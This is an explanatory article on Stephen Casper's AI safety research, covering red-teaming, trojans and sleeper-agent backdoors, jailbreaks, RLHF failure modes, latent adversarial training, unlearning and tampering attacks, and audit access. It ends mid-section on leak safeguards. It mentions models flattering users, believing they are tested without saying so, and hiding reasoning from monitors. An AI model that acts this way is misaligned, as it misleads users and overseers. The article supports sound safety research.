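# Stephen Casper's research on red-teaming and durable safeguards for open-weight AI models

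## Finding flaws in vision and language models, 2021–2023

Stephen "Cas" Casper is a computer scientist who studies how safeguards on AI models fail and how developers could make them last. He interned at UC Berkeley, then became a doctoral student at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell. He was working on adversarial attacks and interpretability there when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast. He has since finished his PhD, done a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and become an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. He also leads a research stream at MATS, which pairs newer AI safety researchers with mentors. The stream's topics include open-weight safeguards, AI incidents and the technical rigor of AI laws.

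A neural network's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Its activations, or latent states, are the internal values it computes while processing an input. Developers first train a model on a large body of data and then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again, so it matters who has them. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a service.

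Red-teaming means searching for inputs or changes that make a model behave badly. Ordinary test data are a poor substitute because they reveal only the failures that somebody thought to include. A trojan, or backdoor, is an extreme case of a failure that such data can miss. It is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so the model can pass every test whose data lack the trigger.

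### Adversarial images that people can read

Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier confidently wrong. The changes look like faint noise to a person, so people learn little from the attack except that the classifier is fragile. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Max Nadeau and colleagues wanted attacks that a person could describe in words. Casper and Nadeau were equal first authors.

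Their method starts from an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures. Instead of altering the pixels of a finished picture, they altered the activations in one of the generator's inner layers. The later layers turn those activations into shapes and textures, so the alteration comes out as something visible, such as a cluster of colored balls. In the most successful version they pasted the result into a photograph as a patch covering one sixteenth of its area, and adjusted the alteration $\delta$ to solve

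$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $t$ is a random transformation such as a change of angle, and $l$ is the patch's location. $A$ assembles the doctored image, and $C$ is the classifier under attack. The first loss term shrinks as the classifier's confidence in $y_{\text{targ}}$, the attackers' chosen wrong answer, rises. Averaging over photographs, transformations and positions forces $\delta$ to work in general rather than on a single image. The second term penalizes fine-grained, noisy patterns. In a "disguised" variant, it also favors patches that look realistic and resemble something other than the target class, because a classifier that answers "fly" when the patch shows a fly has not made a mistake.

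One attack aimed to make a classifier mistake bees for flies, and its patches kept showing colored circles. This suggested that the classifier had learned to treat a bee together with colored balls as a fly. To test this, the researchers pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". They call this a copy/paste attack. It is a stricter test than the patch because a synthetic patch may work through a pattern no one can see, whereas the traffic light works only if the researchers have correctly understood the error.

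The synthetic patches also worked when printed. The team photographed its ten best next to nine everyday objects, and the classifier's average confidence in the wrong answer was 31%, though the spread was as large as the average. The evidence for the copy/paste attacks is weaker. For each attack, the researchers showed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted object had the greatest effect, and a person had to look through the patches and guess which objects to try. They described this work as a proof of concept and said they were working on a more rigorous test.

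### Planted trojans as a test of tools

A person who finds one bug this way has no idea how many others the tool missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by planting the bugs themselves. Casper was first author. The team fine-tuned an image classifier on slightly corrupted data until it contained 12 trojans, four of each of three types:

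- Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted anywhere in the image. A smiley emoji produces the answer "bullfrog".
- Style trojans respond to the texture of the whole image, so that a piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler".
- Natural-feature trojans respond to an object that simply happens to be in the photograph. A fork produces "cicada".

The corruption affected only about one image in 3,000 for the patch and style triggers, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Patch and style triggers worked between 82% and 100% of the time, and natural-feature triggers worked between 31% and 43% of the time.

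The team first tried 16 saliency tools, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's answer. These tools can only analyze images the user already has, so the researchers made the test much easier by supplying images that contained the trigger. Most tools still struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the classifier.

Feature-synthesis tools construct an input from scratch to provoke a chosen answer, so they need no such images. The researchers tested seven tools from earlier work and two new ones of their own. They showed the resulting pictures to ten groups of 100 people. Nine groups each saw one tool's pictures, and the tenth saw all of them. Each person picked the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time,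 and none worked for style trojans. The group that saw all nine tools' pictures did best, but its lead was not statistically significant.

Among the best individual tools were the feature-level adversaries of 2021, a variant of them, and a new method named SNAFUE. SNAFUE searches a collection of natural images for ones that produce activations similar to those of a synthetic patch, which automates the guesswork in a copy/paste attack. These tools came from Casper's own line of research, so the ranking would carry more weight if outsiders had run the benchmark. The limited performance of even the best tools is harder to dismiss, because real faults are probably harder to find than the planted trojans used in the test. The researchers point out that networks tend to learn such trojans especially strongly, and people debugging a real system don't get a list of eight candidates that includes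 the right answer.

In image classifiers, pictures of what activates a network's inner neurons helped people less than pictures of what activates the single output neuron for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues took this as a sign that studying selected neurons is a poor way to understand a model's overall behavior.

### Should interpretability have to be useful?

In February 2023 Casper turned that suspicion into a general argument. *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve blog posts, begins by observing that almost every plan for making AI safe includes tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, yet engineers hardly use them. Casper argued that an engineer would compare such a tool with every other way of finding or fixing a fault, and would give it no extra credit for being difficult or interesting. He would accept an explanation of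 a network if it predicted how the model would treat new inputs, guided an edit that changed the model's behavior as intended, or yielded a simpler program that could replace the network, but not merely because it told a plausible story about a neuron.

The sharpest posts concern mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into circuits, small groups of connected neurons with an identifiable function. Casper criticized its leading papers for relying on hand-picked examples. One group of researchers had used synthesized pictures to argue that a certain neuron responded to cats, foxes and car hoods, and then checked this against real photographs that activated it. Casper asked why they didn't just use the photographs, since they relied on them for the check. A separate study with human subjects had found that photographs showed more clearly what a neuron responds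 to.

Casper's deeper objection was to the choice of tasks. The papers explained how networks did simple things, such as detecting curves. A person could write a program for a task like that, and can therefore guess what program the network has learned, but people use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write the program. He argued that the hard part is finding the right hypothesis about a mechanism, and that by studying toy problems, the field had avoided testing whether it could do this at scale. He concluded that automating this step was the only mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritize. He also suggested a neglected alternative, latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations during training.

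Readers disputed particular points. One replied that full automation set the bar too high, since it would be enough if the human labor stayed constant or grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. The strongest opposing argument came in April 2025 and was not addressed to Casper. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that opacity itself is the danger, because developers who cannot see how a model reaches its outputs cannot rule out that it is deceiving them. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who are skeptics, report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that Amodei hopes to achieve "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. On this view, the shortage of useful tools in 2023 proved little, because basic science tends to come before its applications and a benchmark of known bugs does not measure the ability to catch a model that behaves well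 whenever people are watching. Casper had already conceded part of this, since he wanted exploratory work to continue but not to take up most of the field's effort.

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favors work it expects to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress, as Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both decisions are consistent with the sequence's critique.

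Yet Lindsey's reasons for urgency are similar to Amodei's. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people catch less by reading their output. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors in production built on tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

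*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this type. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the method did better than agents without it. This test follows the logic of the trojan benchmark, which plants a fault and then measures which tools help to find it. Casper's standard of evidence has held up well. The defenders were right that a model's internals would be worth reading, but so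 far no one has been able to explain them as completely as they expected.

Casper's own position also changed. In January 2025 he was a contributing author, alongside Nanda and Lindsey, on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), and two months later he wrote about a new proof of concept for useful interpretability.

### Red-teaming without a definition of failure

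Casper's work on images had largely avoided disputes over what counts as an error, since everyone agrees that a bee is not a fly. With language models, it is often unclear whether a sentence is harmful, or even false, until someone has read many examples. Automated red-teaming tools of the time skipped this problem by starting with a classifier that already recognized bad output. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) criticized this approach because a developer who has such a classifier can simply filter out the bad text and has little need of a red team.

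Their alternative has three steps.

1. Explore. The team samples a large number of outputs from the model, groups them by similarity, and draws evenly from the groups to get a varied set.
2. Establish. People read and label the set, settling on the labels as they go, and the team trains classifiers on the result.
3. Exploit. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, trains a second language model to write prompts. It earns reward when the target's reply looks harmful to the classifiers, and also for keeping its prompts varied.

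In the main experiment, the team looked for false statements from GPT-3, an OpenAI model. They had planned to label statements as true or false by common knowledge. When they read the samples, they found that many, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", fit neither label because they were opinions, vague remarks or obscure facts. So they added a third label, "neither". Their dataset, CommonClaim, contains 20,000 statements, each labeled by two people. About 60% were labeled true, 22% false and 18% neither. The two annotators gave the same label 60.5% of the time and directly contradicted each other 11.7% of the time.

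The classifiers rated 30% of the original samples as false, compared with 74% of the replies to the adversarial prompts. Those prompts centered on Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia, and elicited text resembling political misinformation, although the labeled training data contained almost no political statements.

In a control run without the third label, the researchers repeated the attack using classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing set of claims labeled only true or false. The classifiers judged 95% of the replies false, a higher rate than in the original attack, but the replies had no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic descriptions of violent events that made no factual claim. The prompt writer had been rewarded for eliciting text that fit neither of the classifiers' categories. The attack failed in the same way when ChatGPT supplied the labels instead of people.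 The case for defining harm during the process is that people work out what they object to by looking at what a particular model produces, and that an optimizer will exploit whatever a ready-made definition leaves out.

The 74% figure calls for some caution because the classifiers that produced it had also provided the reward. On held-out data, they recognized only 44% of the common-knowledge falsehoods, and several of the published replies are too garbled to be true or false. A smaller experiment on toxic text had a better check, a separate toxicity classifier used in place of a human judge. It flagged under 1% of the ordinary output of GPT-2, an older model, and 31% of its output under attack.

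### The limits of human feedback

Casper and colleagues noted that their procedure was a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method companies then used to fine-tune chatbots. The CREAK failure is therefore a small example of what can go wrong with any of those chatbots. Casper, Xander Davies and 30 co-authors surveyed such failures in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), with Casper and Davies as equal first authors.

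RLHF begins with a model already trained on a large amount of text. People compare pairs of its outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model $\hat r_\phi$, learns to predict those judgments. The developer then adjusts the language model's weights $\theta_{\text{new}}$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}}}\big[\hat r_\phi(x)+\lambda_p(\theta,\theta_{\text{new}},x)\big]$$

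that is, the average predicted approval of its outputs $x$, plus a term $\lambda_p$ that typically discourages it from straying far from the original model. Without that term, language models often drift into nonsense that happens to score well. The trained model $\pi$ is the "policy". The survey sorts most problems by the stage at which they arise, and calls a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Tractable problems are those that better RLHF could reasonably address.

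| Stage | Tractable problems, for example | Fundamental problems, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Careless errors; biased or malicious evaluators | People judge difficult work badly and can be misled |
| Reward model | Testing it is costly and indirect | One function cannot represent a diverse society; models exploit its errors |
| Policy | Attackers can exploit it; its outputs lose variety | It can learn a wrong goal from correct rewards |

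Some of the fundamental problems can be shown with simple arithmetic. Suppose evaluators always see that answers of type A are worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but evaluators notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise score them 0. Type A wins six comparisons in ten, so the model learns to produce A, although B is worth at least four times as much on average. Other problems have experimental support. In one experiment that the survey cites, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Evaluators also disagree with each other, in roughly a quarter to a third of cases in several companies' data, and a single reward model then learns the majority's preference. Casper and colleagues admit that there is no sharp line between the fundamental problems and the rest. They advised using RLHF as one of several safety measures,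 chosen so that they do not all fail in the same way.

Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, involves both tractable and fundamental problems. The survey lists pandering to evaluators' biases as tractable, but it classes as fundamental the problem that RLHF rewards what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

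The episode supports the survey's account of the mechanism, because OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval and the resulting model flattered them. It is weaker evidence that the problem is fundamental, since OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery by going back to the earlier version. But users could see the flattery. When a model gets approval for answers with errors that people can't detect, nobody complains, and the company has no obvious reason to withdraw the model.

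## Latent adversarial training, unlearning and tampering tests, 2024–2025

RLHF rewards a model for its outputs, so it can teach a model to refuse a request without removing the knowledge needed to fulfill it. In a 2023 blog post, *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Casper built a research agenda on this difference between suppressing a capability and removing it. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, kept drawing forbidden answers out of leading models. Other researchers had undone safety training by fine-tuning models on as few as ten examples, and in some cases on harmless data. So little training could hardly have taught the models anything dangerous, which suggests that they already had the capability.

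Casper compared fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around the mechanisms a model learns in pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. He wanted developers to restrict what models in high-stakes uses know to what they need, either by keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data or by changing a model's internals directly. At the time, he was experimenting with one of the direct methods, latent adversarial training (LAT).

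### Training against perturbed activations

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model to handle them. It can fix only the kinds of failure the search finds. A trojan's trigger could be any string of characters, so a search through prompts will probably miss it.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for adversarial perturbations to a network's activations instead of its inputs. It treats the early layers as a function, $f$, that turns an input $x$ into activations, and the later layers as a function, $g$, that turns those activations into an output. Each round of training has three steps.

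1. Compute the activations $f(x)$ for a training example.
2. Keep the weights fixed and find the perturbation $\delta$ of those activations that most increases the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the desired output $y$. The perturbation may not be larger than a chosen limit $\epsilon$.
3. Keep $\delta$ fixed and change the weights to reduce the loss.

With $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the whole procedure aims at

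$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain nonsense word. Its early layers must encode the word somehow, and its later layers respond to that internal signal. Someone searching through prompts has to guess the word, but a perturbation to the activations only has to imitate the signal. Training the later layers not to react to it could disable the trojan without anyone learning the trigger. However, perturbations can also produce activations that no real input would. A large perturbation limit $\epsilon$ may waste training on these, while a small one may keep perturbations from ever reaching the signal.

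Casper and Schulze, as equal first authors, and their colleagues tested this reasoning in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Earlier researchers had used LAT mainly to protect classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Casper's team planted trojans in several models, then fine-tuned them on clean data that contained none of the triggers, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training, or random perturbations as a control.

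In an image classifier, latent adversarial training (LAT) produced all the best trade-offs between robustness and accuracy on clean images. Its improvement over the starting model was 68% larger than adversarial training's, both for patch trojans and for 18 kinds of attack excluded from training. The difference was only 1.5% for natural-feature trojans and about 1% in a text classifier.

In Llama 2, a Meta chatbot with 7 billion weights, LAT removed the same trojans better than adversarial training when the team fine-tuned on one set of conversations, and worse when it used another. In some runs, all three kinds of training entrenched the trojans further. The researchers also found that LAT was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose $\epsilon$.

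### Aiming at a known harm

In this untargeted version, the perturbation pushes the model away from the right answer in whatever direction raises the loss most. But developers often know which behavior they want to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon, even though they may not know which prompts will draw it out.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the search a target. Five of the paper's six core contributors were at MATS, and Casper and Hadfield-Menell shared the senior role. Each prompt came with a harmless completion $y$ and a harmful one $\tilde y$. The search looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful completion most likely,

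$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

and the weight update then trains the model to give the harmless completion anyway.

The team first added targeted LAT to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. After refusal training alone, Llama 3 8B complied with 14.3% of harmful requests when a second language model kept rewriting the prompt, and with 13.5% when the attacker supplied the first words of the reply. With LAT, the rates were 3.3% and 6.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate LAT's effect, because the team also added a related method that perturbs the prompt's representation before the first layer.

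On Llama 2, the same combination matched or beat R2D2, a method that trains against adversarial text, on all but one measure. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the network and about 36 times as many GPU hours. However, the researchers could jailbreak their defended Llama 3 by hand, for example by disguising a request as a history question.

The gains were larger against trojans. Other researchers had trained each of five models to answer harmful requests when given a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove these trojans with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but it had little effect by itself. For one keyword, which the team had not used in training, a network that scores the safety of replies gave the triggered model −10.1 before training, −4.3 after preference training, and +2.5 after preference training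 with LAT.

The researchers suggested that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, named after an earlier experiment in which adversarial training failed to remove a trojan and could even strengthen it. Five keyword trojans are weak evidence for that claim, especially since the team knew roughly what the hidden behavior was.

In a 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper said that latent adversarial training had helped but had not solved the problem as he had hoped, and that he had made it a lower priority. Other researchers still compare newer defenses with it, as in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026).

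### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge or abilities. Researchers first wanted it to remove private data or copyrighted text. It also appeals to people working on safety, because no prompt can draw out knowledge a model doesn't have. But it is hard to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge or just no longer produces it in its outputs.

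In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich trained a version of Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter, using text that replaced details from the books with generic terms. GPT-4 then rated how familiar the model seemed with Harry Potter when it continued passages about him, and it scored 77% lower than the original model. Lynch, Guo and colleagues evaluated the model in eight more ways in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). The three equal first authors were at MATS, and Casper was one of two equal last authors.

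| Test | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Still less familiar than the original, though Llama 2 was weak in both languages |
| Jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Opening lines or summaries of the books in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning on about 10% of the books | Familiarity came close to the original model's |
| Trivia questions | Beat the original on short answers; only slightly behind on two-way choices |
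| Reading answers from the activations | As accurate as for the original on easy questions |
| Comparison with telling the original to feign ignorance | The unlearned model showed less familiarity |
| Related subjects | Lost some familiarity with English mythology and the making of the films |

The fine-tuning result is the weakest evidence of surviving knowledge, because 8,000 sentences from the books can teach a model about Harry Potter again. The trivia questions didn't teach the model about the books, so it either already knew the answers it got right or guessed them. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity rating overstated how well the method worked, because a model scores high on it by using terms specific to Harry Potter, and the training had taught this model to avoid them.

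A reader of *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning* had recommended fiction for such tests because it is harmless and easy to separate from other knowledge. Casper replied that this easy separation might be a drawback, because a useful method would have to remove expertise in a field such as biotechnology without damaging knowledge of related sciences.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a test closer to that problem in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing a manual for attackers, they asked about precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous knowledge. A model that fails the questions therefore probably lacks what an attacker needs, but passing doesn't show that it can put the steps together. Part of a score can also reflect skill at taking tests. Guessing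 among the four options should score 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three language models all chose the right answer to 405 of the biology questions, nearly a third, without seeing the questions.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, RMU. It trains a model to push its activations toward a random direction when it processes hazardous text, and to leave them unchanged otherwise. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed the idea into circuit breaking. If $a$ stands for the original model's activations on harmful text and $a'$ for the new model's, training minimizes

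$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(a,a')\big)$$

Circuit breaking trains a model with a loss term that reaches zero once its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, which makes the harmful output break down. A second term keeps activations on harmless text close to the original. Circuit breaking cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine kinds of attack and a control with no attack. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that a few simple changes to one of those attacks broke the defense every time.

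Unlearning was also Sheshadri and colleagues' third use for targeted LAT. Adding it to RMU and to an older method improved forgetting on WMDP with little loss of general capability. They then trained the unlearned models for up to 20 steps on the same two passages from the material to be forgotten. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models' scores when unlearning had not included LAT, and 59.9% when it had. Two passages can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so much of the knowledge must have survived unlearning with or without LAT.

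Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered unlearned knowledge without training on hazardous text. RMU had lowered one model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated passages brought it back to 61.6%. Removing one direction from the activations at each layer brought it to 64.7% without changing any weights. They concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does. A second unlearning method held up better against removing directions, with a score of 45.1%, but fine-tuning on a thousand harmless passages fully restored the knowledge in every model they tested.

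The finding has held up. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) also reports that retraining on benign data restored harmful capabilities that two unlearning methods had suppressed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still treats the work of Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive attack on unlearning methods.

### Tampering as a test

A tampering attack changes a model's weights or activations, not just its input. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can carry one out, yet Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 reported no such tests. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked how well models withstand tampering and whether tampering can reveal weaknesses to prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Zora Che, a MATS fellow, led the study, and Casper was second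 author.

The team used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. They added one publicly released model, for a total of 65, and tested each with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed activations, one deleted 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model on either Wikipedia text or biology papers.

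To compare the methods, the researchers subtracted the general ability each one destroyed from the hazardous knowledge it removed:

$$S=\frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-W(\text{random})}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned model, $W$ is the score on WMDP's biology questions and $U$ is a combined score for general ability. A perfect method would score 1. The table gives the best version of each of four of the eight methods. One of the four, ELM, trains a model to imitate someone who knows nothing about the subject.

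| Model | Unlearning score $S$ | WMDP biology, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |

Testing the circuit-breaking model with prompts alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone. LAT had slowed relearning in the earlier study but did not help here. Tampering raised the score by 31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU with LAT. The two studies used different base models and settings, and LAT is sensitive to settings. Only TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, withstood tampering, with a score of 36%, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

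Che and colleagues report that the other methods could be undone in 16 or fewer fine-tuning steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, although their appendix lists some runs of 25 to 50. Their most telling attack used one step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, which raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text could not have taught the models that much, so this is some of the best evidence in the study that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

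The attacks also tended to succeed on the same models. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation in how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's score, which the researchers took as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. Part of this overlap arose because the prompt attacks largely repeated one another, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks agreed less. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also found that the unlearning methods best at resisting fine-tuning on the forgotten subject differed from those best at resisting fine-tuning on other subjects, a difference that a single robustness score would hide.

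The third finding matters most to people who test closed-weight models. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack in 60 of the 65 models.

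### From 65 models to a new one

Testing with prompts can show only the worst behavior anyone has elicited so far. Casper argued in his 2025 talk that fine-tuning could give a more cautious estimate. If fine-tuning brings out hidden capabilities at least as well as any other attack, a model that withstands it should withstand prompts too. He therefore wanted developers of closed-weight models to make tamper resistance a goal as well. At the time, the best defenses could withstand only dozens of fine-tuning examples.

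In theory, tampering should be the stronger attack, because a prompt affects a model's output only through the activations it causes, so someone who could set all the activations could imitate any prompt. In practice, tests search only a limited range of small perturbations or a few steps of training, and they may miss behavior that a clever prompt would elicit.

The count of 64 out of 65 also overstates the evidence, because nearly all the models came from eight training runs and every one started from Llama 3 8B. Even eight successes in eight independent trials would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of about 30%. Che and colleagues partly addressed this by using only data from the other unlearning methods to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks. Adding tampering attacks to the data improved the predictions. This fairly tests how the approach would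 handle a new unlearning method, but not a new base model. Later unlearning research has not moved to much larger models either. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), which scores each method by the most successful of several jailbreaks, uses Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its method with RMU on Zephyr and a smaller model.

Two of the study's results show where the estimate can fail. The team repeated its experiment on nine versions of Llama 3, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. On those eight, fine-tuning beat the five standard prompt attacks but did not generally beat Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The researchers also tried to predict performance on a different set of biology questions from the UK AI Security Institute. Once they accounted for each model's ordinary WMDP score, the results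 of most tampering attacks added little to the prediction.

A tampering attack that succeeds on a new model is strong evidence that the model still has the capability, and can be enough to refute a developer's claim to have removed it. If the attack fails, standard prompts will probably fail too, but a better attack might succeed. A failed attack is weaker evidence about standard prompts if the developer trained the model against the same fine-tuning attacks that the tester uses.

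## Access for auditors, evidence in policy and records of AI agents, 2024–2026

An AI audit is a structured evaluation that looks for risks and checks whether a system meets some standard. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed-weight model only if the developer allows it. As of January 2024, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading models had worked mainly by sending prompts and reading the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such audits can miss serious faults and give people false confidence in a system. Casper and Carson Ezell were equal first authors and the central writers in a team of 21.

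### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | Standard test sets, handwritten attacks, attacks copied from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights | Attacks using gradients, perturbed activations, interpretability, fine-tuning |
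| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | The same tests, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Review of the data and methods, and better-aimed tests |

Auditors with only black-box access can't try every possible prompt, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, which matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

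With grey-box access, an auditor can see that a change to the prompt has made a harmful reply more likely even though the model still refuses. White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change to each internal value would affect the output, so the auditor can improve an attack step by step instead of guessing. Researchers built some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 with the gradients of an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

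Fine-tuning can expose abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Casper and colleagues had only scattered evidence for this in 2024, but the 2025 tampering study gave it much better support. Their case for interpretability is weaker. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, the chatbot could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. But a capable chatbot's activations will usually reflect what users say about themselves, whether or not it panders, so this test would often be inconclusive.

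Outside-the-box access is useful even to an auditor who has the weights, because weights don't come with a record of how the developer produced them. An auditor who knows that the people who rated a model's answers all came from one social group can look for that group's biases. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. Working code is useful too, since finding the right fine-tuning settings can take weeks.

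*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it works the same way on every system, shows how the product behaves in practice, and carries less risk than stronger access. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors more access when people want more scrutiny. Auditors should also always disclose what access they had, they argue, because a clean result means little to a reader who doesn't know what the auditor was able to try.

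### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers object that deeper audits could leak their weights or trade secrets, and a leak could also help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguards against leaks.

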